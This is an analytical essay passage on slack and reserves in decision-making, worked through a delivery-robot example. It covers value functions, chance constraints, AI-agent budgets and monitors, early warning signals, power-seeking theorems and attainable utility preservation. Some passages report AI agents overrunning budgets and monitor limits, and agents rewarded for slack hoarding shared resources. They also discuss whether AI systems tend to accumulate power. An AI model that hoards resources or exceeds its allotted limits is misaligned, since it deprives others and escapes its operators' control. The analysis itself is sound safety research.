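The average gain from a reserve does as well in the table as the general candidate, and it can be calculated directly from the value function, which gives the best expected result obtainable from each state. This suggests the deflationary view that an agent with a value function doesn't also need a concept of slack.

The robot that can turn back shows how this works. Let V(c) be its best expected score from further deliveries when it has c units of charge. Going home scores 0, and running out scores −20, so V(c) is −20 if c is below 10. Otherwise V(c) is the larger of 0 and

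1 + 0.9 × V(c − 10) + 0.1 × V(c − 15).

| Charge | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected further score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |

These values already include the benefit of every reserve. Going from 20 to 25 units adds one delivery, and the next 5 units add nothing. A robot that maximises V therefore turns back below 25 units without a separate rule about slack. The same calculation for 100 units gives 7.85, the average we found for the rule of turning back below 25 units.

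An agent that adds a bonus for slack to its expected score will count the slack twice. Suppose the owner of a robot with a fixed plan adds 0.05 to its score for each unit of reserve. Eight deliveries with a 10-unit reserve then score 7.24 + 0.50 = 7.74, and seven with a 20-unit reserve score 7.00 + 1.00 = 8.00. She switches to seven and loses 0.24 of a delivery on average, because the 7.24 already included the benefit of the 10-unit reserve.

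This argument seems correct for an agent that knows its value function. The replies to it concern agents that don't.

### An agent that can't compute its value function

The robot's value function has only a few entries, but most agents face far too many states to calculate theirs. Sometimes no computable set of measures can decide every case, however fast the computer. Fritz's example is ranking computer programs by which ones can simulate which others. A computable set of measures that decided every case would solve the *halting problem*, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

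A bounded agent therefore has to estimate its value function, and slack can help it do so. Chess players similarly count pieces to estimate how good a position is, even though having more pieces isn't the aim of the game and a perfect player wouldn't need to count them.

The general candidate is defined by what the agent could achieve, so it can be as hard to calculate as the value function. But a lower limit is often easier to find. If the robot finds one way to make seven deliveries and get home despite 20 units of extra use, its slack for seven deliveries is at least 20. The robot can establish this without comparing that plan with every other plan or knowing how likely the extra use is.

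This reply justifies using slack as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that slack has any value beyond what the value function already includes, so a deflationist can accept it without changing their view.

### Contingencies nobody has thought of

The second reply is that an agent may not know what its value function should cover. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes an *unforeseen contingency* as a possibility that the agent doesn't think about when it decides. In the paper's example, someone can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. Saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment is worth 10, or −100 if there is a revolution.

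If she thinks only about rain, she will probably invest, since 10 is the highest value. But if the chance of rain is 50%, the umbrella is better on average once the chance of a revolution exceeds about 4%.

Overlooking the possibility of a revolution is different from giving it zero probability. Telling someone that there might or might not be a revolution says nothing about how likely it is. The remark would make no difference to a person who had already ruled out a revolution, but it could change the thinking of someone who had never considered one.

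Standard models of knowledge can't represent this difference, because they assume that people who don't know something are aware that they don't know it. A basketball fan may realise that he doesn't know how Vancouver did against Sacramento. But if he has never imagined the league starting a team in Toulouse, he doesn't realise that he doesn't know whether it will.

The deflationist can answer that an agent needs to foresee only how well things could turn out, not why. A commuter with a good estimate of how long each route takes can choose between them without listing every possible cause of delay. Dekel and colleagues (2001) describe this as replacing unforeseen external possibilities with foreseen payoffs. Their version of Kreps's theorem supports this, because the agent it describes acts as if it had a list of future preferences, even if it can't say what events would lead to them. They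 also cite a related result by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that if the parties to a contract all know which payoffs are possible, it doesn't matter that they can't foresee the events behind them.

This answer is only partly successful. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the agent foresees the payoffs or only acts as if it did, and they doubt that Maskin and Tirole's result would apply in the second case. The theorem also derives the agent's list of possible preferences from how much flexibility it already chooses to keep, so an agent can't use it to decide how much flexibility it ought to keep.

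But the reply from unforeseen contingencies isn't decisive either. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described reasonable-looking choices that no set of probabilities could explain, which showed economists what a new theory had to do. The 1998 survey reports that nobody had found a comparable example for unforeseen contingencies. Without one, it is hard to show that a suitable value function couldn't describe the behavior of an agent that keeps slack for surprises.

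An agent can add an entry for "something else" to its model. Suppose the robot's owner finds from her records that on some outings a problem she hadn't listed uses up 10 extra units. If this happens on fewer than about one outing in 42, her best fixed plan is still eight deliveries. If it happens more often, she should plan seven. She needs records of how often such problems arise and how much charge they use, but she doesn't need to know what the next problem will be. For a new robot, or a city it has never worked in, she has to choose a reserve without such records.

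## Using a slack measure as a limit, an alarm or a goal

An agent can use a measure of slack to decide when to stop, when to call for help, or what to aim for. A measure that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

### A floor under the agent's slack

A *slack floor* is the least slack the agent is allowed to have. Before each action, the agent works out how much slack the worst possible result would leave. If that is below the floor, it does something safer. The robot's rule of turning back below 25 units is a floor of zero, because the next delivery may use 15 units and the trip home uses 10. Control barrier functions apply the same idea continuously.

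A hard floor must cover the worst case, however rare. Suppose one delivery in a million uses 30 units. To be certain of getting home, the robot would have to turn back whenever it had fewer than 40 units left, and it would average 6.52 deliveries per outing instead of 7.85. Under the old rule, it would fail to get home on fewer than one outing in 100,000, so the new rule means 1.3 fewer deliveries per outing to avoid an expected loss of less than 0.0002.

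### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* allows the agent to break a limit with some small probability ε:

probability that the robot gets home ≥ 1 − ε.

If the plan is fixed in advance, an ε of zero allows only six deliveries, 1% allows seven and 5% allows eight. The rare 30-unit delivery adds very little to the risk.

Whether a plan satisfies the limit ε depends heavily on the period that ε covers. The eight-delivery plan loses the robot on 3.8% of outings, so it satisfies a 5% limit per outing, but over 20 outings the owner has a 54% chance of losing a robot. If she wants a 5% limit for a year of 250 outings, she has to choose the seven-delivery plan, which gives a 4.3% chance of losing a robot during the year.

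A chance constraint also lets the agent take any risks it likes, as long as the total stays within the limit. Suppose the robot can turn back, and its owner tells it to make as many deliveries as possible with at most a 5% risk of running out per outing. On 43% of outings it has 20 units left after eight deliveries. If it then always attempts a ninth, it runs out on 4.3% of all outings, which is within the limit. The constraint therefore allows the ninth attempt, even though we already know that it lowers the robot's score.

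Finally, the agent needs to know the probabilities. If one delivery in five is costly instead of one in ten, the eight-delivery plan's risk rises from 3.8% to 20%. A hard floor at 25 units doesn't depend on how often deliveries are costly.

### Budgets for AI agents

Some developers now set limits of this kind for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a report of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They propose giving each agent a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, tools, budgets, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. Their monitor tracks

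utilisation = the largest share used of any budget, including time.

One minus this figure is the share of the scarcest resource that is left, so it is a simple measure of slack. Ye and Tan suggest a warning at 80% utilisation. When several agents split a budget, they suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning each agent's unused share to a common pool.

Utilisation doesn't account for how much work remains. An agent that has used 80% of its budget and finished 95% of its task is probably safe, while one that has used half its budget and finished a tenth of its task is likely to run out. Laxity avoids this problem by subtracting the remaining work.

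In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it. A contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and three rounds of revision, compared with six rounds and no token limit without a contract. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The average run under contract used only 7% of its token budget, so the saving probably came from the limit on rounds or from including the budgets in the agents' prompts.

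In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics without exceeding their shared budget. But one agent, whose own limit was 40,000 tokens, used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens used by a call to the model only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but not the one that breaks the limit. The remedy is the same as for the robot. If one call can use up to 16,000 tokens, the agent shouldn't start a call with fewer than 16,000 left.

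A third experiment compared settings on 50 logic puzzles. Agents with no extended reasoning and an 8-second limit solved 70%, and those with moderate reasoning and a 30-second limit solved 86%. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the utilisation figure or the reserve, so they support caps and budget reminders more than measuring slack.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that, for safety, developers should build AI systems from many specialised agents, each with deliberately restricted abilities, permissions and budgets. They want a system to have enough of each capability for its task but less than it would need to do serious harm. This sets a maximum as well as a minimum for slack, since an agent could misuse spare capability.

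The paper reports no experiments and defines no measure of slack. Its nearest concept is the *optimality gap*, which is how far an agent falls short of an ideal agent with unlimited resources. This gap measures what the agent's limits prevent, not what they leave spare. Hyland and colleagues call for a formal classification of resource limits but acknowledge several difficulties, including that an agent with a limit on planning might compensate with other resources and that agents that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. Both are workarounds in the sense used for the baker, and a limit that ignores them won't constrain the agents.

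### Falling slack as an alarm

An alarm leaves the agent free to act but warns someone when its slack gets low. The threshold depends on how fast slack can fall and how long a response takes. If a firm's cash can fall by £5,000 a week and arranging a loan takes six weeks, the alarm should go off when cash falls to £30,000. A higher threshold gives more time to respond but causes more false alarms.

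People often can't measure slack directly. For example, a lake may be close to turning from clear to murky without anyone knowing how much more pollution it can absorb. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his co-authors drew wide attention to an indirect sign called *critical slowing down*, in which some systems take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

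To see what this does to the data, suppose that a share a of any deviation from normal remains the next day, and that each day also brings a new random push with a variance of 1. The variance V of the deviations then settles where V = a²V + 1, so

V = 1/(1 − a²).

The correlation between one day's deviation and the next is simply a.

| Share of a deviation left after a day | Days for a deviation to halve | Variance |
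|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer who sees variance and day-to-day correlation rising together can therefore suspect that recovery is slowing, without a detailed model of the system.

### Missed and false alarms

These signals measure how quickly a system recovers, whereas slack depends on how far something can push it before it fails. A system can recover faster even as it loses slack. The system is like a ball in a valley. If the valley becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly and the signals rise. But *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes valleys that become narrower and steeper. The ball then returns faster, so variance and correlation fall even as the ball gets easier to knock out, and an alarm set to go off when they rise would miss the danger.

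*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews cases of both kinds of error: some systems shift abruptly without slowing down first, and others slow down without an abrupt shift. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports another failure to find the signal.

Researchers can also overrate the signals by studying only systems that collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that collapsed by chance, with no approaching tipping point, and found that common warning signals gave more false positives than usual. This is probably because a chance collapse tends to follow a run of pushes in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

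When collapse is rare, even a fairly good alarm gives mostly false warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are about to collapse, and the alarm goes off for 90% of them but also for 20% of the others. It will correctly flag 18 lakes and wrongly flag 196, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating this trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on a signal, and finds that detection can be unreliable even under ideal assumptions.

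The signals have done better in the laboratory. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied a heated device that can start producing loud, self-sustaining sound. When the experimenters held the settings constant at a safe level, the signals stayed nearly flat and gave no false warnings. The faster the experimenters moved the settings towards the tipping point, the less warning time they had.

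Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signals on honeybees. In their colony simulations, a year of data produced no lasting, statistically significant signal. Even with frequent measurements, such a signal took about 1,600 days to appear. They then analysed temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, and five survived after treatment.

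Proverbio and colleagues scored how well each indicator separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and the correlation between successive readings scored 0.38. Mean temperature scored highest, at 0.66. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the result suggests looking first for a direct measure of condition, even a crude one.

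### Rewarding an agent for holding slack

The third use is to make slack part of the agent's objective. Besides the double counting described earlier, a large enough bonus for slack can stop the agent from doing its job.

Suppose the robot's owner adds a bonus to its score for each unit of charge left at the end of the day. The robot that turns back averages 7.85 deliveries and uses about 92 units. If the bonus is worth more than about 0.085 deliveries per unit, the robot scores higher by never leaving the depot, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

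A small bonus for slack causes trouble when others need the same resource. Suppose two robots share 200 units of charge a day, and the first has seven customers and a battery that holds 150 units. Any bonus for stored charge gives the first robot a reason to fill its battery. The 50 units beyond an equal share let it make one extra delivery in about 800 outings, but the second robot, left with 50 units, averages three deliveries instead of 7.85. Capping the bonus at 115 units, the most the first robot could need, would prevent most of the hoarding. But to set that cap, the owner must already know the point beyond which extra charge is wasted.

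### The power-seeking theorems

An agent may keep its options open even without a bonus for doing so. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a hall and settle in one of three rooms, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. A room has the highest reward in 18 of them, so shutting down is optimal in only a quarter. The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours the hall, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and a particular room.

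The theorem has important assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent acts optimally in it.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, apart from the labels on the states.
- The agent can't reach either set by some other action.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

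Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give little support to fears that AI systems will disempower humanity. An agent can prefer more options without being willing to do anything to get them. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also cites work by Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

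His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could neutralise a dangerous agent by offering it Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but then we could no longer predict the agent's behaviour by counting states, as the argument about shutdown does. The hall with interchangeable storerooms raised the same problem for empowerment.

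Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own rewards, so what it would do if someone rearranged them doesn't directly predict its behaviour. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the theorems about any particular system. But it offers no reassurance about an agent with an explicit reward for slack, because we already know, without a theorem about most reward functions, that such an agent wants more options. Whether it will take options from others depends on the size of the reward and on what else it values.

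### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a method that works in the opposite direction, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals that the agent isn't supposed to pursue. Let Qᵢ(a) be the best expected score the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a. The agent then maximises

reward for a − λ × average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

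where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value penalises both gaining and losing the ability to achieve other goals.

Suppose λ is 0.1. If taking 50 extra units of charge would raise the first robot's attainable score on other goals by 4, the penalty is 0.4. That is far more than the robot would gain on its own deliveries, so it leaves the charge for the second robot. If a normal delivery lowers that attainable score by 1, the penalty is only 0.1, and the delivery is still worth making. In small simulated worlds, the method reduced damaging side effects even when the designers generated these other goals at random.

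The penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. If the first robot parks in front of the charger and gains nothing by it, the second robot can't recharge, but the first receives almost no penalty. The method discourages sensible reserves as well as hoarding. It also requires a safe way to do nothing, which the driver of a fast car doesn't have.

### When many agents see the same spare capacity

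Agents can also deprive each other of capacity without hoarding any. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 language-model agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed the server's capacity as zero.

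In one controlled test, agents that had tried only server B never tried server A in 1,152 decisions unless their instructions explained that A could recover. With that explanation and a more detailed report, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A 99% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 58%. A report of zero slack can therefore stop agents from using capacity that has returned, so they need to know how old the figure is and whether it could have changed.

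Ezaki and colleagues then showed agents a record of a successful job on A. Nine agents remained with one round left, in which A could finish six jobs and B two. In four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so the groups completed about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the average would have been 7.40.

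Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all the agents in a group had the same number, the averages were 5.12 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.50 for Gemini. Haiku chose A in every case.

Ezaki and colleagues measure unused capacity as eight minus the number of jobs completed, and they use no formal notion of slack. But their formula for the loss when everyone chooses A shows slack at work. With n jobs, h rounds left and capacities a and b, the avoidable loss is

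min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

With nine jobs and one round, this is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero. In both cases where it is zero, Haiku's agents still all chose A, and the groups finished every job.
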